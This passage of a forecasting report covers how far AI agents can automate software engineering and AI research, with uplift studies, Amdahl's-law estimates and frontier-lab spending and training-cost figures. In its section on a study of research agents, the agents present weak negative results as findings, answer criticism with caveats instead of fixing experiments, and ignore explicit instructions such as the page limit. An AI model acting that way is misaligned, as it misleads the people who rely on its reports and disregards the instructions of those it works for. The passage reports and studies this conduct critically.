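In his view, current AI lacks three abilities that such projects require: picking out the relevant details from a lot of information, learning continually from the work, and noticing which methods are succeeding. An engineer who finishes one part of a program understands the rest slightly better, but an agent that loses its memory after each task does not. He concluded that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. He counted about 16 doublings from a horizon of two hours, which would take until 2035 at seven months each. Reaching full competence might take a few more years. At four months per doubling, he got the early 2030s.

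The builds of 2026 support part of this argument. By Sumner's estimate, the Bun port was three times the size of Writely. Agents could hardly have attempted a project the size of the port when Newman wrote. But the port's agents copied a design that people had worked out over five years. Carlini's agents had more to design, and as their program grew, their fixes began to break other parts of it. The notes they left for the next session helped but were a poor substitute for an engineer's memory of the project.

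How much the argument matters for AI development depends on how easily the work can be divided. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them separately. If 100 person-years of work could be split into 100 independent one-year jobs, agents would need a horizon of only 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Newman replies that large projects can't be split this way, because what people learn in one part changes their plans for the others.

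One of his readers, who has worked on language-model research, replied that AI research does divide well into smaller projects. The reader said the average project takes three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. Exceptions such as GPT-4 last a little longer, but teams can break them up. The reader expected AI to automate projects by 2028 that now take two or three researchers three to six months. Each of these takes 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work, and agents would need 6 to 7.6 doublings to reach that length. At four months per doubling, they would reach it between May and November 2028, which is consistent with the reader's forecast.

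### Engineering without a research result

That forecast assumes that research is difficult for agents mainly because it takes a long time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI models, further credit for specialised chips and full web access. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers.

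The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aim within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

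More money or time would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half of the model budget and finished hours early. They also knew about the problems, because AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms that the human authors later made. The agents went through dozens of rounds of AI review without receiving an acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit.

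Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newman is a co-author, so the study isn't independent support for his view. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Kirgis and colleagues have released material from the experiments so other experts can judge it.

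A top conference sets a high standard, and a laboratory can use many experiments that would never make a paper. Even so, the results suggest that a forecaster should divide a project by kind of work as well as by length. Agents can take over much of the coding where a complete specification and automatic tests exist, but people still have to choose the questions, judge the evidence and decide when to abandon an approach. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff described a similar division to METR in autumn 2026, saying that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

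## How much more a staffed project completes with AI agents

On most projects AI agents work alongside engineers, so a forecaster needs to know how much the agents add to what the engineers would complete alone. Uplift is the output of a person or project with AI tools divided by the output without them. Estimates range from below 1, meaning the tools slow people down, to about 10. They vary so much partly because researchers measure different things, such as finished tasks, merged code, released products or money saved.

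### Amdahl's law

Faster coding speeds up only the part of a project that consists of coding. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers that can run only part of a program on several processors at once. His argument leads to a simple formula:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes on the work AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If coding takes half the time and agents make it ten times as fast, the result is:

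1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

A 20-month project would then take 11 months, one for coding and ten for everything else. Instant coding would save only one more month.

In practice, p, the share of effort that agents speed up, may be well below a half. In the COCOMO II staffing example, writing the program takes 34 per cent of the effort in the main construction phase, so coding ten times as fast makes that phase only 1.4 times as fast. If agents also made design and testing ten times as fast, p would be 74 per cent and the phase would be 3 times as fast.

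The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but people may have more code to review when agents write it. If the extra review made the other half of the 20-month project take 20 per cent longer, the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

### Finished tasks

The early randomised trials measured how many tasks developers finished or how long each one took. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a random subset of their developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 6 to 46 per cent). Less experienced developers gained more.

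METR's 2025 randomised trial found the opposite. Experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The slowdown is a poor guide to the much stronger agents of late 2026. The misjudgement is still relevant, because these developers overestimated their speed by more than 40 per cent and many later claims about uplift depend on what users report.

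### Merged code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company over 28 months. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

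Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

These figures also reflect everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gave their main estimate, an uplift of 1.46. Two other methods, which compared developers only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than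 its direction.

The gain seems to reflect more work, not just smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Developers produced 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories (code collections) created since 2022, but only 12 per cent more in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. A project that builds on a large old program will probably gain less than the average.

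Review became the bottleneck. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

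Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But code can become harder to maintain without developers undoing more changes.

Other evidence that review has suffered is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

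The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI. It set no limits on spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### Released products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect on output, from lines of code to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

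| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
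| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by about 145 per cent, excluding those by agents working alone, which is nearly five times the 30 per cent increase in releases. The usual summary slightly exaggerates this contrast by including those agents' commits, which brings the increase to 180 per cent. Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate the effect of such agents on releases, since the agents can't release software directly.

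The averages may also be too high for a professional team. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 62 per cent among the most active quarter, who made about 21 commits a week before adoption, and by 217 per cent among the least active quarter. However, counting releases can miss real gains, because a major new version and a small bug fix each count as one release.

More releases did not bring more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether customers need time to find the new apps or many of the extra ones aren't worth finding.

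### Why the effect shrinks

At every stage, people have to do something with the output of the stage before. They have to organise lines into working files, review pull requests, and decide when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with the same kind of formula that economists use to combine labour and compute:

gain at this stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

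A is the gain at the previous stage, and θ (theta) measures how strongly the present stage depends on it. The elasticity σ measures how easily more output from the previous stage can replace human effort at this one. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines, so the predicted gain in files is:

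[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

Putting each result back into the formula gives ratios of 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured ratio for releases was 1.10. Under this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent if people did no more work at the later stages.

The model is only a rough guide, since it fits two numbers to five results and holds human effort fixed. Agents did much better at several stages than the model predicts, probably because they do more than write lines of code. An agent that opens a complete pull request skips some of the stages where autocomplete loses its effect. The gap between code and releases could therefore narrow as agents take over later stages.

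In the meantime, a project can move people to where the work piles up. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more of the staff's effort going to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### Does uplift grow during a project?

Both studies of agents found that the gains increased over time, but they point to different causes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. They link most of the gain to accumulated use, although productive developers also accumulate use faster. They couldn't separate the effect of use from that of better models, because new models came out while use was rising steeply.

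Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of the increase. They looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, who had therefore all used it for about the same time. The effect declined and levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1 were its leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool did not improve during the study, showed no such rise.

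If the gain comes from practice, a planner should allow for a slow start whenever new staff join. If it comes from better models, experienced users will gain too, but the estimate will depend on which models come out during the project.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish much larger numbers than these studies do, but most of those numbers measure how much staff use AI, not how much more they complete. Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90 per cent according to the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

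Neither figure is enough to calculate uplift. If writing code took 34 per cent of the staff's effort and Claude did 80 per cent of it instantly, the project would go about 1.4 times as fast. But if the staff wrote as much code as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, the company would produce five times as much code, and Claude's share would still be 80 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also counts setting up infrastructure as engineering, so Claude's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the engineering work.

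For comparison, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports traceable AI use in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period it covers. The true share is probably higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The figure also measures pull requests, whereas Anthropic's measures code.

Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck as the company with the doubling target. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint there, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under the same law, AI would have to take over at least 99 per cent of the original work for a hundredfold gain, and at least 99.9 per cent for a thousandfold gain.

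The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported appears to be the median answer in a March 2026 poll, described by gentic.news, of 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain across all of a person's work would require AI to speed up at least 75 per cent of it, even if that part then took no time. METR's trial is another reason to be careful with such estimates.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly describes this as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. This measure counts an hour spent on a failed attempt the same as an hour that produces something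 useful.

If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of a researcher's, which is a generous assumption, the organisation would have 4.1 times the labour of its human staff alone. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.6, its output would be about 2.3 times as high, or less if experiments had to wait for chips.

OpenAI also published figures that show what people still do:

- More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.
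- High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.
- Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had also grown a lot.

The company expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. Its figures are useful for tracking change within one organisation. But OpenAI and Anthropic both measure their own work and sell the agents they use, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded.

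### Pricing work that nobody did

Estimating how much AI saved on a finished project requires guessing what the project would have taken without it. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) shows how easily that guess can go wrong. Six students spent a term using AI to build an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The program had about 21,000 lines, not counting tests.

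Neves and colleagues first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. They later found two mistakes:

1. They had estimated the cost of AI by counting tokens, although the coding agent had a flat monthly price.
2. They had priced the imaginary professional team at wages from Brazil's largest cities, about 85 per cent above those in the region where the students worked.

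The corrected calculation is:

35.2 hours of student work × $6.67 ≈ $235

$235 + $69 for AI tools = $304

329 hours of professional work, at regional rates = $3,005

$3,005 ÷ $304 ≈ 9.9

Nearly all of the change in the ratio comes from the wages, though Neves and colleagues blame both mistakes for inflating it. The old estimate valued a hypothetical professional team's hours at a much higher rate than the hours actually worked. Using the same city wages for both would have given a ratio of about 11. Fixing the cost of the AI tools hardly matters, because dividing the old $5,678 estimate for the professional team by the corrected project cost of $304 still gives 18.7.

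The corrected ratio still depends on two uncertain numbers, the hours the students worked and the hours professionals would have needed. The students logged fewer than six hours each over a whole term, and if they forgot to log half their time, the ratio falls to 5.6. They guessed afterwards that professionals would have taken 329 hours. As with gotree, the nominal COCOMO II formula gives a much higher figure, about 12,700 hours, so the ratio varies greatly with the estimate used.

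It would be more reliable to estimate, before the work begins, how many hours it would take without AI, or to have another team do a sample of the same tasks without AI. Both would take more effort than asking the team afterwards, and few organisations would want to have the same tasks done twice.

### Easy gains first

Even an accurate measurement early in a project may be a poor guide to the rest of it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. The apples stand for possible improvements to something such as a training algorithm. With all the improvements together counting as 1, the share still left to find is:

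share left = k × e^(−r₁x₁ − r₂x₂) + (1 − k) × e^(−r₁x₁)

The agents can find a share k of the improvements. The project spends x₁ on people and x₂ on agents, and r₁ and r₂ measure how quickly each finds improvements for the money. Suppose agents can find 40 per cent of the improvements and search ten times as fast per dollar as people, with r₁ at 0.1 and r₂ at 1 per million dollars. The returns then fall quickly:

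| Spending on agents | Share of all improvements found |
|---|---|
| First million dollars | 25% |
| Second million | 9% |
| Third million | 3% |

A million dollars spent on people at the start would have found 9.5 per cent. Agents are more than two and a half times as productive over that first million, but this doesn't justify replacing the staff. Under the model, the project should switch back to people after spending about $1.8 million on agents, which cannot get past 40 per cent at any budget.

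The agents therefore provide a one-off gain. Once they have found what they can, people keep reducing what is left at the same proportional rate as before. A stronger model raises k and brings another one-off gain. Progress may still look smooth from outside, because companies release new models often and each human discovery can open up more work for agents.

Cunningham and Shetty cite the public contest to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible. A human contributor's new optimiser, Muon, cut training time by 21 per cent, while two AI-assisted changes saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since Muon arrived when the record was about half an hour and competitors have since brought it down to 1.4 minutes.

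By one estimate, AI agents in March 2026 could add about a week of professional work to a well-studied optimisation problem. Another estimate from the same source is around a month. Both are rough and based on scattered evidence, and later models can probably do more. Running the same agent twice would not double the gain, because the second run starts with fewer easy improvements left.

The model describes repeated attempts to improve one thing, and it leaves out the help that agents give to people. It fits feature development less well, because each new feature brings new easy tasks. This may be why uplift grew over time at the company that He and colleagues studied. A forecaster can more safely extrapolate from early savings when a team is building new features than when it spends months tuning the same training method.

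## What one frontier laboratory spends, and on what

A laboratory pays for engineers, agents and experiments from one budget, so a forecaster who knows how it divides the money can tell roughly how much of each it has. Few laboratories publish that division, so analysts have pieced it together from stock-market filings, leaked accounts and estimates of how many chips a company runs.

### Three budgets side by side

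Epoch AI compared Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last row divides spending on research compute by spending on staff.

| | Anthropic (all of 2025) | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
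| Inference (running models for users) | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Counted under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute per dollar of staff | At least 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The amounts cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. At the same pace for a full year, Z.ai would have spent $366 million on research compute and MiniMax would have spent $189 million.

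The sources differ too. The Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts in order to list. Epoch AI worked out the Anthropic column from a few figures in The Information, a technology news site, which had seen the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025:

$5.2 billion loss + $4.5 billion revenue = $9.7 billion of expenses

$4.5 billion revenue × (1 − 0.40 gross margin) = $2.7 billion of inference

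$9.7 billion − $2.7 billion − $4.1 billion for training = $2.9 billion left over

The $2.9 billion covers marketing, offices and everything else as well as salaries, so Anthropic's ratio of 1.4 is a minimum. If "other" costs are also counted as staff for the Chinese companies, MiniMax's ratio falls to 1.1 and Z.ai's to 1.5, on either side of Anthropic's, so the ratios don't show that the Chinese companies rely twice as heavily on compute. All three ratios also include the pay of people who do no research.

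### What Anthropic's accounts changed

Anthropic's application to sell shares, filed in October 2026, provides a check on the leaked figures. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a draft, reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Epoch AI's figure of $6.8 billion for compute was only 7 per cent too low. Its total was 23 per cent too low, mostly because it put everything except compute at $2.9 billion instead of $5.3 billion.

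Different definitions may explain some of the gap. For example, the $5.2 billion loss was before depreciation, and companies often leave share-based pay out of such figures. But the gap has a large effect on the ratio. If research took the same share of compute as in Epoch AI's table, research compute cost about $4.4 billion, and the minimum falls from 1.4 to 0.8 dollars of research compute per dollar spent on staff.

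Even the accounts don't show how much compute went on research. Tom's Hardware estimated it for the first half of 2026 by subtraction:

$8.95 billion of compute − $2.38 billion for serving customers − up to $0.64 billion for free users = at least $5.93 billion

That is 66 per cent of the compute bill, up from about 51 per cent a year earlier, and includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company runs its machines as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving, so outsiders can't check the split.

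Spending then grew quickly. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that $5.0 billion of compute that quarter came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than Anthropic's multi-year contracts.

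The amount of computing power therefore grew more slowly than the bill. If the short-term machines cost 50% more per hour, a premium chosen only for illustration, the quarter's $9.9 billion bought as much computing power as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices. The quarterly figures are also unaudited, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that its information is incomplete and may change.

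### From electricity and rent to chips

When a laboratory publishes no accounts, analysts can start from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into numbers of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix, then dividing the capacity by the power each type of chip draws, including its share of the server's power. It reported the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

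A second calculation starts from reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing by rental prices gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power figures. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power figures give 384,000 and the spending figures give 506,000. The spending method has to convert a yearly bill into a rate of spending on one date, which is hard when spending more than doubles in a year.

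The calculation for Anthropic at the end of 2024 shows the steps. Reports put its cloud spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI estimated a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the turn of the year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 per chip-hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

The 90 per cent range is 145,000 to 298,000. Epoch AI assumed the reported spending could be off by about 20 per cent in either direction, and the figures in the accounts later fell within that margin.

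The evidence for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, though Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42 per cent as large as OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the difference, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that it uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

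### The final run and everything before it

Press reports often count only the final training run as the cost of a model. That leaves out staff and most research compute, including compute used for unreleased models, even though the team may have used what it learned from them to build the next model.

OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, a tenth of its spending on research compute. To compare this share with those at MiniMax (22.6 per cent) and Z.ai (12.3 per cent), Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because companies pay for compute before they release the models trained on it.

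Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to devote more of their compute to final runs, because followers can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that account, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, though that is a low estimate because Denain and Wu couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the total.

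Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's table lists $142 million for the last nine of those months. MiniMax presumably spent something in the other three, so one of the periods is probably wrong. If the twelve-month total was higher, the share spent on final runs was lower.

All these shares are of money spent, not operations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people debug or wait for the next job, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

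DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example of a final-run cost that people mistook for the cost of a project. In its technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared the figure with the whole budgets of American laboratories. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but its spending on final runs was $500 million, about 90 times DeepSeek's figure, and covered several models.

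If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of research compute as at the other three companies, the total would have been:

$5.6 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million

$5.6 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $58 million

Staff would add $8 million to $23 million at the Chinese companies' ratios of compute spending to pay. These estimates are guesses by analogy, since DeepSeek may have run its research quite differently, and they don't assign V3 any share of other models' costs. Even so, the estimated total is six to fifteen times the published figure. V3 is still a cheap model by this estimate, but $5.6 million would not have been enough to produce it from scratch.

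### How many people work on a model

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which cites the filing. At its third-quarter rate, the company was spending about $7.4 million a year on compute per employee.

Headcounts for companies that don't file accounts are much less certain. Epoch AI's database of AI companies, updated on 23 November 2026, includes staff numbers. An analysis of these headcounts put growth at about 1.7 times a year for OpenAI and 3 times for Anthropic. Those numbers are based on media reports. Since 2023, market research firms have counted about twice as many people at OpenAI, but they haven't published their methods. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

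According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than its staff, increasing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's compute. If both trends held, compute per Anthropic employee would rise by about a third a year. The effect on each researcher's output depends on how well labour and compute can substitute for each other, which data from four laboratories did not settle.

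Estimating a laboratory's headcount from its revenue is risky. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. The figure in Anthropic's filing is $6.6 million, which is the past twelve months' revenue divided by the staff at the end of that period. Four times the third quarter's revenue, divided by the same staff, gives $12.8 million. In a company growing this fast, a forecaster who mixed the two measures would get the headcount wrong by a factor of about two.

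None of these numbers is the size of the team that built a model, and the usual ways of counting that team measure different groups:

- Total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and customer support. It is the right number for a payroll, but far too high for an effort model.
- Technical headcount leaves those people out. It still includes engineers who keep the product running and researchers working on other models.
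- The list of authors on a model's technical report covers a single model, but gives the same space to someone who worked on it for two years and someone who helped for a week. It may also omit people whose ideas failed.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the number of full-time staff from author lists by assuming what share of their time contributors gave to each model. For most models, they assumed a range of 5 to 80 per cent, with a median of 20. A list of 300 names would then represent 60 full-time people at the median, with a range of 15 to 240. At the paper's estimated median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity and taxes, a year's work by those 300 contributors would cost about $20 million, with a range of $5 million to $79 million.

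A forecaster could therefore put the same project at 60 people or at several thousand. For estimating person-years, the author list, adjusted for part-time work, is probably the best of the three, as long as the forecaster uses it for one model and not for the laboratory's whole research effort.

### What training cost up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues covered 45 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it came out. They charged each training run for the value its hardware lost during the run, rather than the hardware's full price, because a developer that buys chips can use them again.

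They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, about 28 per cent a year. As a formula:

value at the start = purchase price ÷ e^(0.322 × age in years)

cost of the run ≈ value at the start × 0.322 × years of use

Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, and the developer bought them a year earlier for $40,000 each, including each chip's share of servers and networking. When the run starts, each chip is worth about $29,000 and is losing value at about $9,300 a year. The run uses 2,466 chip-years, so it costs about $23 million in depreciation, before electricity, although the hardware cost $400 million to buy.

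The same method gives $40 million for GPT-4, including electricity, compared with $800 million to acquire the machines. A laboratory that already has the machines, or can rent them, needs about $40 million for one more run, while a newcomer that has to buy them needs $800 million before it can start.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.6 a year. The cost of any one model is much less certain than the trend. They considered their estimates accurate only within a factor of three to four for models trained on Nvidia-style chips, and within a factor of five for models trained on Google's own chips.

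*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also included the cost of experiments and research staff for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, hardware 47 to 65 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Leaving out equity reduced the staff share to 22 to 33 per cent in one version of the paper and 19 to 33 per cent in another.

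These shares come from an earlier period and shouldn't be used in a current budget. Cottier and colleagues accounted for experiments by multiplying the compute of the final training run by 1.2 to 4. Denain and Wu's figures imply higher multipliers of 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI, partly because they counted all of a company's research over a year, not only the work behind one model. A higher multiplier reduces staff's share of the budget. In Epoch AI's table, staff account for 25 per cent of the combined cost of staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai, even though those figures include employees who do no research.

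### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The calculation starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023:

$40 million × 2.4⁴ ≈ $1.3 billion

The low and high ends of the confidence interval for growth give costs of $640 million and $3.7 billion, so a run costing less than $1 billion in 2027 would not have been a great surprise.

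Anthropic's accounts don't give the cost of individual runs, so the forecast can only be tested indirectly. OpenAI's $500 million for final runs provides a first check, halfway through the period. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those from the forecast's method, so $500 million of rented compute would be about $250 million by that method. The trend puts the largest single run in 2025 at $230 million. OpenAI's spending covered several models, so its largest run probably cost somewhat less than the trend predicts, though the difference is well within the error of the estimates.

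The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's compute bill, which came to $18.8 billion over nine months. If research took 66 per cent of that, as it did in the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $12.4 billion on research compute. Its final training runs would have cost $1.2 billion if they took the same share of research spending as OpenAI's, or $2.8 billion if they took the same share as MiniMax's. Halving these figures to match Cottier and colleagues' method gives $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion for all the models together. A single run could have cost more than a billion dollars only if the total was near the top of that range and one model took most of it.

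By 2027 a billion-dollar model would need a much smaller share of the spending on final runs. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute. If that increased fourfold again, with 66 per cent still going to research and a tenth of that to final runs, spending on final runs would reach about $10 billion, or $5 billion by the forecast's method. A billion dollars would be a fifth of the lower figure. The forecast therefore looks likely to come true if final runs keep their share. Laboratories that put more of their compute into agents and experiments could grow just as fast without ever making such a run.

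Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the threshold much sooner. Cottier and colleagues quote his prediction that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars in 2024 and up to ten billion within the following two years. This was too high if he meant the cost of computing time. All of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 came to about half a billion dollars, and a ten-billion-dollar run would have taken more than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. His figures are close to the trend for the price of the machines themselves. The hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, and Cottier and colleagues found that such purchases grew 2.5 times a year, which gives $2 billion for 2024 and $12.5 billion for 2026.

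## How large a single project could become

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute. A government could spend several times as much if it gave AI the priority that the United States once gave the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Forecasters estimate this upper limit by scaling up from one of those programmes:

1. They find the share of national output that the programme took in its most expensive year.
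2. They apply that share to today's economy, which gives an annual budget.
3. They set aside money for buildings, power and staff, and divide the rest by the price of chips.
4. They multiply the chips by their speed and by the length of a training run.

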